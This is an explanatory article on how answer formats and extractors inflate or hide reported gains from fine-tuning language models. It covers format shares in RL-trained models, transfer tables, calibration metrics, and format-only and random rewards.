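# Does fine-tuning improve a language model's reasoning only in the answer format it was trained on?

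## What does it mean for a gain to belong to one answer format?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples or rewards. To find out whether fine-tuning helped, they give the model the same test questions before and after and compare the scores. A higher score may mean that the model now reasons better, or only that it has learned to give its answers in the form the test accepts, such as a single letter.

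The answer format is everything about how an answer is requested and how the model gives it. A gain belongs to one format if it appears in that format but disappears or shrinks greatly when the same questions are asked in another. Researchers have studied this mostly on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and on a few small commercial models, so their findings may not hold for the largest ones.

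### Two ways to fine-tune a model

The first round of training produces a base model, which can only continue text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on later training, gives the example of a base model that continues a quiz question with more quiz questions, because that is what usually follows in its training text. Fine-tuning may begin from a base model or from one that already follows instructions. In either case, the starting model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning under study.

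In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective as minimising the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives the target answer y after the question x. The target answer includes its layout, so the model learns the layout along with the content.

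In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop of sampling several answers to each question, scoring them with a grader, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In mathematics and code, the grader is often a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. A correct answer that the program cannot find receives no reward, so training can change where the model writes its answers as well as what they are.

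### How a benchmark turns text into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The model writes a response to each question, often several paragraphs long. A program called the extractor finds the final answer in that text, and the evaluator compares it with the key. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the extracted answer matches the key.

Extractors can be quite simple. The one in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five text patterns in order, including "the answer is" followed by a letter, and a line that starts with a letter and a full stop. A small language model then reads the response too, and the extractor uses the model's reading when there is one. Many extractors don't use a model this way. Inspect, the evaluation software published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a scorer that takes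 whatever follows "ANSWER:" and another that accepts any pattern the evaluator defines, both described in its *Standard Scorers*. If the pattern is absent, these scorers mark the response incorrect and keep it in the total, as UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains, so a right answer in the wrong place counts as wrong.

Some evaluators don't have the model write a response. They put each answer option after the question in turn and take the one whose text the model assigns the highest probability. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and found that the answer format makes a large difference. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 60.2% on a public leaderboard that compared the probabilities of the answer texts, and 78.6% in Meta's own test, where the model picked a letter. Both tests gave the model 25 worked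 examples first. Other details of the two setups may have differed too, but the model received no training between the tests.

### The three layers of an answer format

The correct answer to "Which planet has the shortest day?" is Jupiter. An evaluator can ask a model for this answer, or ask about it, in many ways.

| Request | Possible answer | Response type | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A (Mars), B (Jupiter), C (Venus) or D (Earth) | The answer is B | letter | answer the question |
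| Choose A, B, C or D and put the letter in a box | `\boxed{B}` | letter | answer the question |
| Answer in your own words | Jupiter | free text | answer the question |
| How likely is your answer to be right? | 85% | number | rate confidence |
| How sure are you, on this list of phrases? | fairly sure | word from a scale | rate confidence |
| Which of these two questions are you surer of? | the one about the planet | choice of two | compare confidence |
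| Answer, or pass if you are too unsure | Jupiter | free text or "pass" | choose an action |

The wrapper is where and how the model writes its answer. Only the wrapper differs between "The answer is B" and `\boxed{B}`, which is typesetting code that draws a box around the letter. The wrapper often changes a score, though it shouldn't. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows a science question that a starting model and its RL-trained successor both answered correctly. The starting model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the successor put B in a box. An extractor that accepts only boxed answers marked the starting model wrong.

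The response type is the kind of answer a model has to give: a letter, a number, a word from a scale, free text or a list. Changing it can change how hard a question is. With four options, guessing at random scores 25% on average, and a model can also rule out options that look wrong. Neither strategy helps when the model has to produce an answer such as "Jupiter" without being shown any options. Guessing is also a problem in training, because a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct answer reached by reasoning. OpenAI therefore advises developers to consider turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

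The judgement is what the model has to do: answer, rate its confidence, compare two items or choose an action. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used three methods to measure models' confidence. In one, the model gave a whole number from 0 to 100, and in another it chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". These differ in response type but call for the same judgement. In the third, the model chose whether to answer, for +1 point if right and −2 if wrong, or pass for 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − 2(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than two thirds. To do well, the model has to use its confidence to choose an action, and it never states that confidence.

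If a model had a single internal estimate of 85% for the planet question, every confidence row in the table would follow from it. The model would say 85%, or "fairly sure". It would pick this question over one with an estimate of 60%, and it would answer instead of passing. Training that improved the estimate should improve all of these judgements. If the model has instead learned a separate habit for each kind of request, training one may leave the others unchanged.

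### The transfer table

A transfer table shows how much a gain from training in one answer format carries over to others. It has one row for each training format and one column for each test format. Each cell holds the fine-tuned model's score in the column's format minus the starting model's score in that format. In the invented example below, the starting model's accuracy is 50% with letters, 60% on true/false questions and 30% in free text. Three copies of it are each fine-tuned in a different format, and the cells give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

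| Trained on | Tested with letters | Tested with true/false | Tested with free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | **+8** | +1 | 0 |
| True/false | −3 | **+9** | −4 |
| Free text | +6 | +5 | **+7** |

Free-text training improved the model's results in all three formats, so the model had not merely learned to write free-text answers in the expected way. This does not prove that its reasoning improved, since it could also have learned new facts. Letter training produced a clear gain only in the letter format, as its +1 on true/false questions could easily be chance given the limited number of test questions. True/false training improved results in its own format but worsened them in the other two.

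The bold cells are the matched tests, in which the model was trained and tested in the same format. An evaluator who reported only those would find three successes and rank true/false training first, even though it made the model worse on every other test.

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same questions in four formats and trained GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, only on the multiple-choice versions. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points on multiple choice and 1.0 on true/false, did not change on open questions, and fell by 2.2 points on fill-in-the-blank questions. Most of the gain was therefore limited to the format the model was trained on.

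### Measuring stated confidence

Accuracy can't score the confidence columns of such a table, because a stated confidence of 80% on a single question is neither right nor wrong. Evaluators mostly use two metrics, which measure different things. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right, and it states 50% confidence on the other five and gets two right.

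Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The usual version is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of all answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

In the example, accuracy is 80% in the 90% bin and 40% in the 50% bin. Both gaps are 0.10, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. A lower ECE is better. The result can also depend on how many bins the evaluator chooses. For one of their confidence signals, Ghosh and colleagues calculated an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10, on the same 842 questions.

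AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, lower in 2, and the same in 10, so the AUC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71.

AUC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the model halved all its confidences, to 45% and 25%, the AUC would still be 0.71, but the ECE would rise to 0.25. If it gave every answer 60% confidence, the ECE would be 0 but the AUC would be 0.5, because its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward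 for well-calibrated confidence. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUC did not improve.

### Why gains on different scales do not subtract

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to state its confidence on school mathematics problems. ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, while accuracy hardly changed. The fall of 0.71 in ECE and the rise of 0.23 in AUC can't be meaningfully subtracted, even though both measures run from 0 to 1. ECE is an average gap between confidence and accuracy, while AUC is a share of correctly ordered pairs. ECE also had more room to improve, since it could have fallen by up to 0.75 and AUC could have risen by at most 0.47.

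A transfer table with ECE in one column and accuracy in the next has the same problem. A common scale solves it, when one exists. Steyvers and colleagues also had the model say which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Among the pairs where it got exactly one right, they measured how often it had picked that question. This is again the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one, so ratings and comparisons can be scored on the same scale.

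Even on a common scale, a ten-point gain means different things in different formats, because guessing yields 50% on true/false questions and close to nothing in free text. Changing the units can also change which of two gains is larger. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a study of how preferences pass from one model to another through training data, reports an example from a source model that favoured scarlet. The log probability of "red" rose by 11.36 and that of "scarlet" by 11.01, so red had the larger gain on the log scale. Yet scarlet ended with 90% of the probability among thirty colour words and red with 9%. A change in log probability measures the factor by which a probability has grown, so a word that starts very low can grow the most and still end far behind.

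### Two opposite errors

Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language model benchmarks. On a reasoning benchmark, the answer format can make the score too high or too low. If right and wrong answers are equally easy to extract, the score is roughly the share of answers that are right multiplied by the share that the extractor can find.

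A matched test can overstate what the model learned. Suppose a starting model gets 60% of questions right and puts 60% of its answers in the expected place, so it scores 36%. If fine-tuning leaves its answers unchanged but puts 95% of them in the expected place, the score rises to 57%. That is a gain of 21 points for a model that is no better at the questions. Lyu found a large effect of this kind in a released model. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the measured gain from RL fine-tuning was 30.6 points when the extractor accepted only boxed answers, and 9.8 points on the same responses when it also accepted answers stated in the text.

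A test that doesn't match the model's answer format can hide what the model learned. Suppose a starting model answers 60% of questions correctly and the extractor finds 90% of its answers, for a score of 54%. Fine-tuning raises its accuracy to 70% but changes the layout of its answers, so the extractor finds only 70% of them. The score drops to 49%, and a real gain of ten points looks like a loss of five. Losses from poor extraction can be that large. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), scoring by text patterns lowered the measured accuracy of seven open models by between 11.5 and 49.6 points on questions whose answers appear in a given passage. These results don't compare models before and after fine-tuning, but they show that the loss varies widely from model to model. If the loss differs between a starting model and its fine-tuned version, it will distort the measured gain.

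A better extractor can fix a mismatch in the wrapper, but not one in the response type or the judgement. Suppose developers train a model to say which of two questions it is more confident about answering correctly, then test it on stating its confidence as a percentage, and find no gain. The model may have learned only to make the comparisons, or it may have become better at telling which of its answers are right but have had no practice expressing this as a percentage. Both would appear in the transfer table as no gain.

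## How much of a reported gain comes from where the answer is written?

In the ARC-Challenge science question described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B and its RL-trained successor both gave the correct answer, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers counted only the successor's. If this happens on many questions, the fine-tuned model will appear better at science even if most of its answers haven't changed.

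Lyu measured this effect in RL models that other developers had released. Each starting model and its RL-trained successor answered the same questions, and Lyu scored the stored responses with several extractors. Any difference between two scores of the same responses therefore comes from the extractor.

### Splitting a reported gain

The calculation needs two extractors. The public extractor is copied from code that other researchers use for evaluation or training. Lyu wrote the fixed extractor to accept a stated answer whether it is in a box or in the text.

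- Reported gain = RL model's accuracy − starting model's accuracy, both scored by the public extractor
- Fixed-extractor gain = RL model's accuracy − starting model's accuracy, both scored by the fixed extractor
- Format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain
- Format share = format gain ÷ reported gain

For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the reported gain was 30.6 points and the fixed-extractor gain was 9.8. The format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8 ÷ 30.6, or 68%. To combine many comparisons, Lyu divides the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains. Averaging the shares would give too much weight to comparisons with a tiny reported gain, because dividing by a number near zero can produce a share of several hundred percent.

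The fixed extractor looks for a letter in a box, after phrases such as "the answer is", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none, it marks the response wrong instead of skipping the question, because skipping hard questions would raise a model's score. In the comparisons behind the main result, it found an answer in 87% of the starting models' responses and 88% of the RL models', so on average it treated them about equally.

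The extractor's failures were less evenly split between the models in the ARC-Challenge example. It found no answer in 56 of the starting model's 500 responses, but in only 7 of the RL model's. Many of the 56 gave an option in full on its own line, which the extractor's rules don't cover. Another extractor found the correct letter in 43 of the 56. Counting those as correct would raise the starting model's score by 8.6 points and remove most of the 9.8-point gain, so the true share of the gain that comes from format is probably higher than 68% in this example.

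### The result on released models

Lyu looked for RL models that developers had trained directly from a named public base model, using rewards that a program checks, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. The main study used seven pairs of base and RL models from three releases. It tested them on ARC-Challenge, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version with up to ten options). All three tests are out of domain, since the training rewarded mathematics. One prompt asked for the final letter in a box and the other didn't specify a format, although two of the pairs had a default instruction that asked for a box.

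Four of the public extractors can read multiple-choice answers. Two accept only the last box in the response. A third, from the developers of Qwen2.5-Math, usually tries the box first and then looks for a letter in the text. The fourth looks for a line that starts with "Answer:".

A format share makes sense only where there is a gain to split, so Lyu kept only comparisons in which the public extractor reported a clearly positive gain. The fixed extractor also had to be able to read at least half of each model's responses, at similar rates for both models. This left 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, all from one group's SimpleRL releases. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractor and 4.0 with the fixed one. Format gain made up 82% of the reported gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 87%).

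This happened because the RL models used boxes more often. Among out-of-domain responses whose answer the fixed extractor could read, 58.3% of the RL models' responses contained a box, compared with 26.6% of the starting models'. Almost all of the starting models' other answers were in the text, where a box-only extractor can't find them.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses and a third settled their disagreements. They saw the question, the options and one response, but not the correct answer or which model had written the response. Their readings gave a format share of 77%, compared with 82% from the fixed extractor. Their figure is lower because they found answers in about a tenth of the responses where the fixed extractor had found none, and these answers were more often correct for the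 RL models. The sample is too small to show whether the two figures really differ.

No person read these responses, but people have checked responses in a related setting. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compares a strict scorer, which requires a properly boxed answer, with one that looks for the answer's content. Three of its authors checked 215 responses that the strict scorer had rejected and the content scorer had accepted, without seeing how either had marked them. They judged 98.1% of the answers correct.

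### Where the format share is smaller

The 82% depends on the extractor, the prompt and the models.

| Comparisons | Format share |
|---|---|
| Main result, four 7B pairs | 82% |
| Main result, with language models as readers | 77% |
| Only gains reported by the Qwen2.5-Math extractor | 56% |
| One 7B pair on MMLU with a pilot prompt | 31% |
| One 32B pair with a different training recipe | 2.1% |

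The Qwen2.5-Math extractor gave a lower share, 56%, because it also detects answer letters in the text and so missed fewer of the starting models' answers. The two box-only extractors gave 85% and 83%. Almost all of the pooled gain came from extractors that look for a box first, so the 82% reflects that kind of extractor as much as the models. An evaluator using a more flexible extractor should expect a smaller share of the gain to come from format, though it could still be more than half.

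The choice of extractor can determine whether any gain is measured. On the ARC-Challenge responses from the opening example, the measured gain was 30.6 points with the box-only extractors and 1.0 point with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, while the "Answer:" extractor gave a loss of 1.8 points. Across all 112 combinations of pair, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains measured on the same responses differed by a median of 15 points.

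The choice of extractor can also greatly change a single model's score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored the same Qwen3-8B answers to school mathematics problems with three extractors and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a similar fault in their own scorer. When five small models reasoned step by step on ARC-Challenge, the scorer gave them an average accuracy of 14.2%, which is worse than guessing. Searching the same responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised the average to 75.5%. Neither study involves fine-tuning. Errors like these would distort a gain from fine-tuning only if they affected the model's scores differently before and after it.

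The 31% format share came from a pilot in which Lyu put the request for a box in a system message, a general instruction that comes before the question. The two main prompts gave shares of 88% and 86% for the same pair of models and benchmark. In the pilot, the gain was 18.0 points with a box-only extractor and 12.4 with the fixed extractor. But the fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of the starting model's responses, against 24% of the RL model's. When it did find an answer, the starting model was right 55.8% of the time and the RL model 56.7%. Most of the 12.4 points therefore came from the RL model more often giving an answer the extractor could find. Lyu's definition does not count this as format gain, but it is not clearly better reasoning either, so a low format share is not enough to show that a model reasons better.

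The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from the 32B pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, another group's RL recipe. Over nine comparisons, the fixed extractor found almost the whole reported gain, an average of about ten points. The two models also differed less in where they wrote their answers than the models in the four smaller pairs did. When the prompt asked for a box, the starting model used one in 99.2% of its responses, compared with 42.2% for the smaller starting models. Without that instruction, the RL model used one in 14.8%. Lyu said in advance that if answer location accounted for less than 40% of the gain on this pair, the main result would be limited to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. With only one such pair, we can't tell whether the size, the recipe or the starting model made the difference.

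The fixed extractor can also fail. In a 100-question pilot on a Llama-3.1-8B pair, measured accuracy fell 19 points after RL fine-tuning because the RL model had started putting its answers in places the extractor doesn't search. On the questions where the extractor found an answer, accuracy was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after. Applying the same extraction rules to both models is fair only if the rules cover how both models state their answers.

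Lyu did not measure how much of any published gain came from where the answer was written. The SimpleRL-Zoo developers reported that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU accuracy from 38.0% to 56.6%, a gain of 18.6 points. On Lyu's responses from the model before and after training, with the prompt that asked for a box, the gain was 31.8 points with a box-only extractor, 3.8 with the fixed extractor and −12.2 with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. The developers used their own prompt and sampling settings, so it would be wrong to reduce their figure by 82%. Lyu also checked 18 releases of reasoning models and found 17 sets of out-of-domain multiple-choice results. At least 13 of those sets were scored by extracting answers from generated text, so they could contain some format gain, but nobody has measured how much.

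### Strict and lenient scores on the trained task

On free-text mathematics, Lyu's box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. Both the starting and the RL models already used a box in 96% to 97% of the responses that the fixed extractor could read. Large format effects are not limited to tests far from the training task. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, found one on the training task itself, using a wrapper that some of their starting models rarely produced.

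They trained four open models by RL on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A correct answer earned a reward only if it came after four hash marks (####). They then tested the models on 1,319 new GSM8K problems with two scorers. The strict scorer reads the first number after the hash marks. The lenient scorer does the same, but takes the last number in the response if it finds nothing there. The difference between the two accuracies is the reader gap, and strict accuracy equals lenient accuracy minus this gap. Any gain in strict accuracy therefore has two parts:

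strict gain = reduction in the reader gap + lenient gain

| Model | Strict accuracy, before and after | Reduction in reader gap | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% → 75.4% | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% → 41.5% | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% → 91.6% | 14.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% → 85.4% | 15.8 | 4.1 |

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller gap accounts for 93% of the strict gain. The equation splits the gain into two parts but can't establish what caused either. Because the last number in a response may not be the model's final answer, the researchers had people judge 625 responses sampled from three settings. Their judgements put Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain in correct answers at between 2.1 and 4.8 points. With sampling error included, the range is −27 to +30 points. The answers may therefore not have improved, and the strict gain of 64.3 points was at least 34 points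 too high.

Rephrasing the prompt raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict accuracy before any training from 11.1% to 54.4%. RL fine-tuning then reduced the gap by only 16.1 points, while the lenient gain was 3.9 points, close to its earlier value. A clearer prompt therefore achieved much of what training had appeared to achieve.

When Chang and colleagues also rewarded correct answers without the hash marks, Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict gain fell from an average of 62.7 points to 7.3. When they requested and rewarded a boxed answer instead, the gain was 6.9 points, compared with 69.1 for hash marks. SmolLM2, which did not use either wrapper reliably before training, gained about 30 points with each. The format gain seems largest when the starting model uses the wrapper least reliably, which also fits the small format share of Lyu's 32B pair.

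A wrapper learned in training can also persist when the user asks for a different one. When the prompt requested hash marks, Qwen2.5-7B put an answer after them in 95% of its responses before training. After training with boxes, this rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five training runs and rose by 2.5 in the fifth. In the four runs where it fell, almost all the responses without hash marks had a box. Under a strict scorer, this would look like a large loss of mathematical ability. When a program read the whole response instead, the mismatch between the trained and requested wrappers made almost no difference to accuracy.

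Lenient scoring can miss errors because a model can give different answers in different places. In 67 of 500 responses on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, one model trained with hash marks put the correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash marks. In one, it worked out −50 and then reported 50. A scorer that accepts the box would mark these responses correct because of their working, even though the answer the user had asked for was wrong.

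RL fine-tuning can improve more than the format. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, also scored their RL runs strictly and leniently. A short run raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, mostly because the model used the required wrapper more often. When they trained it for 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. By then the model used the wrapper in 98% of its responses and strict accuracy was also 40.8%, so better formatting could add little more. Formatting may therefore account for a large share of the gain early in training and a smaller share later, as the model's answers improve.

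### Format repair that looks like self-correction

The same problem can arise without any fine-tuning. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) had models answer a question, then asked them to review the reasoning in their own responses and fix any errors, without hinting at whether they had been right. Accuracy can rise after such a review even if the model has not changed its mind, because the extractor may have found a readable answer only in the second response. Researchers usually take the higher accuracy as evidence that the model corrected its mistakes.

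Chen and colleagues split the change in accuracy into three parts. The content part is the net change on questions where the extractor could read both answers. The recovery part adds correct answers that became readable after the review, and the loss part subtracts those that became unreadable. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, accuracy rose by 14.5 points, of which 13.8 came from recovery and only 0.7 from content.

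Format can also reverse the apparent effect of having a model review its answer. With one set of prompts, models often ran out of space before giving their revised answer, and reviewing seemed to lower Qwen3.5-2B's MMLU score by 5.3 points. With repaired prompts, reviewing seemed to raise the score by 8.0 points. The part of the change due to the answers' content was close to zero in the first case and −2.3 points in the second, so the apparent improvement came entirely from answers that had become readable.

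The content part of this split leaves out every question with an unreadable answer, although the model's underlying answer may have changed on some of them. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the models' existing reasoning and forced them to finish with a valid letter or number. In the eight settings with the most unreadable answers, this closed a median of 71% of the difference between the total change and the content part. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, still well above the content part of 0.7. The remaining difference could come from real corrections, or the forced ending could itself have helped the model find an answer.

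Reviewing did change some answers. On TriviaQA, a test of short factual answers, Qwen3.5-4B gained 3.3 points, of which 3.0 came from changes in the content of its answers. The two smallest models changed their readable answers much more often, usually for the worse. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3.5-2B lost 5.3 points from changes in content, but its score fell by only 2.3 because more of its answers had become readable.

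## How much does a model gain from learning the format alone?

Lyu's 82% format share came from rescoring the responses of finished models. Other researchers instead fine-tune two copies of a model, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for any answer a program can read. The second copy gets no feedback on whether its answers are right, so its gain shows how far a score can rise without that feedback.

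### A reward for any readable answer

A format-only reward gives one point to any response with an answer the grading program can read, right or wrong, and zero to all others. If the program looks for a box, `\boxed{Mars}` and `\boxed{Jupiter}` both get one point on the planet question, while "The answer is Jupiter" gets zero.

The studies in this section mostly use an RL method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares the rewards of a group of responses to the same question:

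advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 12 of 16 responses contain a box. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each boxed response has an advantage of +0.58 and each of the others has an advantage of −1.73. If all 16 contain a box, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A format-only reward should therefore help most when a model often fails to give a readable answer, and help little when it rarely fails.

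### The gain on MATH-500

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open base model specialised in mathematics, with five rewards. The model's default instruction asks for the final answer in a box. Before training, the model answered 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems correctly. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| A response earned a point if | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
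|---|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| it matched the starting model's most common answer | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| it matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| it contained a box with something in it | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| a virtual coin came up heads | 15.6 | 21.4 |

The format-only reward produced 76% of the true reward's gain after 150 steps, but 47% after 300. Its own gain fell from 22.0 points to 13.8, a drop too large to be chance variation on 500 questions, so any figure for the share due to format should include the number of training steps. These results come from the paper's June 2025 version, and Shao and colleagues kept the 29.1 and 21.4 in the abstract of their 2026 revision.

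More readable answers could explain the gain at 300 steps. With the default prompt, a program could read 78.9% of the starting model's responses. If only those could be scored as correct, the model's 49.4% score means that 62.6% of its readable answers were correct (49.4 ÷ 78.9). Making every response readable at the same success rate would raise the score by 13.2 points, close to the 13.8 observed. But this can't explain the full 22.0-point gain at step 150, when the model scored 71.4%. By then, the model must also have been getting a larger share of its readable answers right.

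### Why rewarding a box changed the reasoning

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a problem by writing a short Python program and predicting its output, although it cannot run the program. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After 150 steps with the format-only reward, 466 of its 500 responses (93%) contained code. The reward does not depend on code, but Shao and colleagues noticed that responses with code were less likely to get stuck repeating themselves. A response that reaches its end is more likely to contain a box, which may be why rewarding boxes increased the use of code.

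They then tested whether code mattered by changing how often the model used it. Forcing each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. When they trained the model with a reward for responses that had a boxed answer and no Python, the gain disappeared, but a reward for correct answers without Python still improved the model.

The format-only gain disappeared when code was banned, which shows that a format-only reward can change how a model solves problems as well as how it presents the result. Code may not account for the whole gain, however. Banning it takes away the model's most accurate method, and that loss could have cancelled a real gain from readable answers.

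The format-only reward can also lower accuracy, as it did for OLMo2-7B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model wrote code in 98% of its responses, but was right 21% of the time when it used code and 40% when it didn't. The same reward raised its accuracy by 8.9 points when combined with a ban on code.

### Gains from random rewards

If random rewards can raise a score by 21.4 points, some of the gain from a format-only reward may have nothing to do with format. Random rewards favour no kind of response on average, so they should not produce a gain by themselves. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a detail of GRPO that limits how much one round of updates can change the probability of each piece of text.

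With the researchers' settings, clipping stops updates from raising a probability once it has grown by 20%. A piece of text with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.85 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. Over many random updates, this difference shifts the model towards what it already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write code, and the share of its responses with code rose above 90%. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain in accuracy, although it rose by chance in some runs.

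Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RL with faulty rewards, describes two alternatives. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. Training might then help the model recall solutions it had already memorized. The other is that strong models from any family can gain from random rewards, and that the effect of clipping is too small to matter. The studies used different prompts and clipping settings, and the review leaves the question open.

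*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated calculation problems, which no model could have seen, to help separate reasoning from recall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when it was rewarded for correct answers. When it was rewarded randomly or for wrong answers, it stayed at its starting level or made small, unstable gains, which the researchers attributed to learning the format. None of these rewards was for format alone, but the result suggests that format alone adds little on problems the model hasn't seen.

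Shao and colleagues found that the true reward raised scores more than the format-only reward on two competition exams. On the AIME 2024 exam, the score rose 15.3 points with the true reward and 10.3 with the format-only reward. On the 2025 exam, written after the models' training data ended, the true reward had a clear advantage over the rewards that did not use the correct answers, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 problems, so a difference of about two points could be chance.

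### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with RL on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail, repeated thousands of times. The model could already do every step with high probability except the last, taking the cube root of 2048. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 36.0% to 72.8%, nearly matching the 73.6% from training on 1,209 problems.

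A model can't learn much new mathematics from one nearly solved problem, so the researchers asked whether it was only learning the format. They repeated the training, this time giving a point for every readable answer, right or wrong. The table compares this format reward with the reward for correct answers when the model trained on all 1,209 problems. The last column divides the gain from the format reward by the gain from rewarding correct answers.

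| Test | Before training | Format-only reward | Correct-answer reward | Format-only share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0% | 65.0% | 73.6% | 77% |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1% | 45.9% | 50.6% | 79% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2% | 29.9% | 33.6% | 68% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1% | 17.6% | 32.4% | 39% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 22% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 17.1% | 15% |
| Average | 17.6% | 28.7% | 35.9% | 61% |

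On average, the format-only reward produced three fifths of the gain. Its share was much smaller on the AIME exams and on Minerva Math, a set of university science problems. Differences in how often the model already boxed its answers don't fully explain this. Before training, it boxed 59% of its answers on Minerva Math and 60% on MATH-500, yet the format-only reward produced 39% of the gain on Minerva Math and 77% on MATH-500. Many of the Minerva problems may have been too hard for the model whatever the format. The researchers reported the saved version of each model with the best average score across the six tests, which probably makes all the trained scores slightly too high.

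When the model was trained on the wind problem alone, the gain was split similarly between format and correctness. The format-only reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 65.4%, and rewarding the correct answer added another 7.4 points. When the researchers replaced the problem with its last step, "Calculate the cube root of 2048", and rewarded the correct answer, the model averaged 30.0% on the six tests, compared with 35.0% for the full problem. That 30.0% is only 1.3 points above the average from the format-only reward on the 1,209 problems. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems to help more when the problem takes several steps of reasoning.

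### Unreadable answers and missing answers

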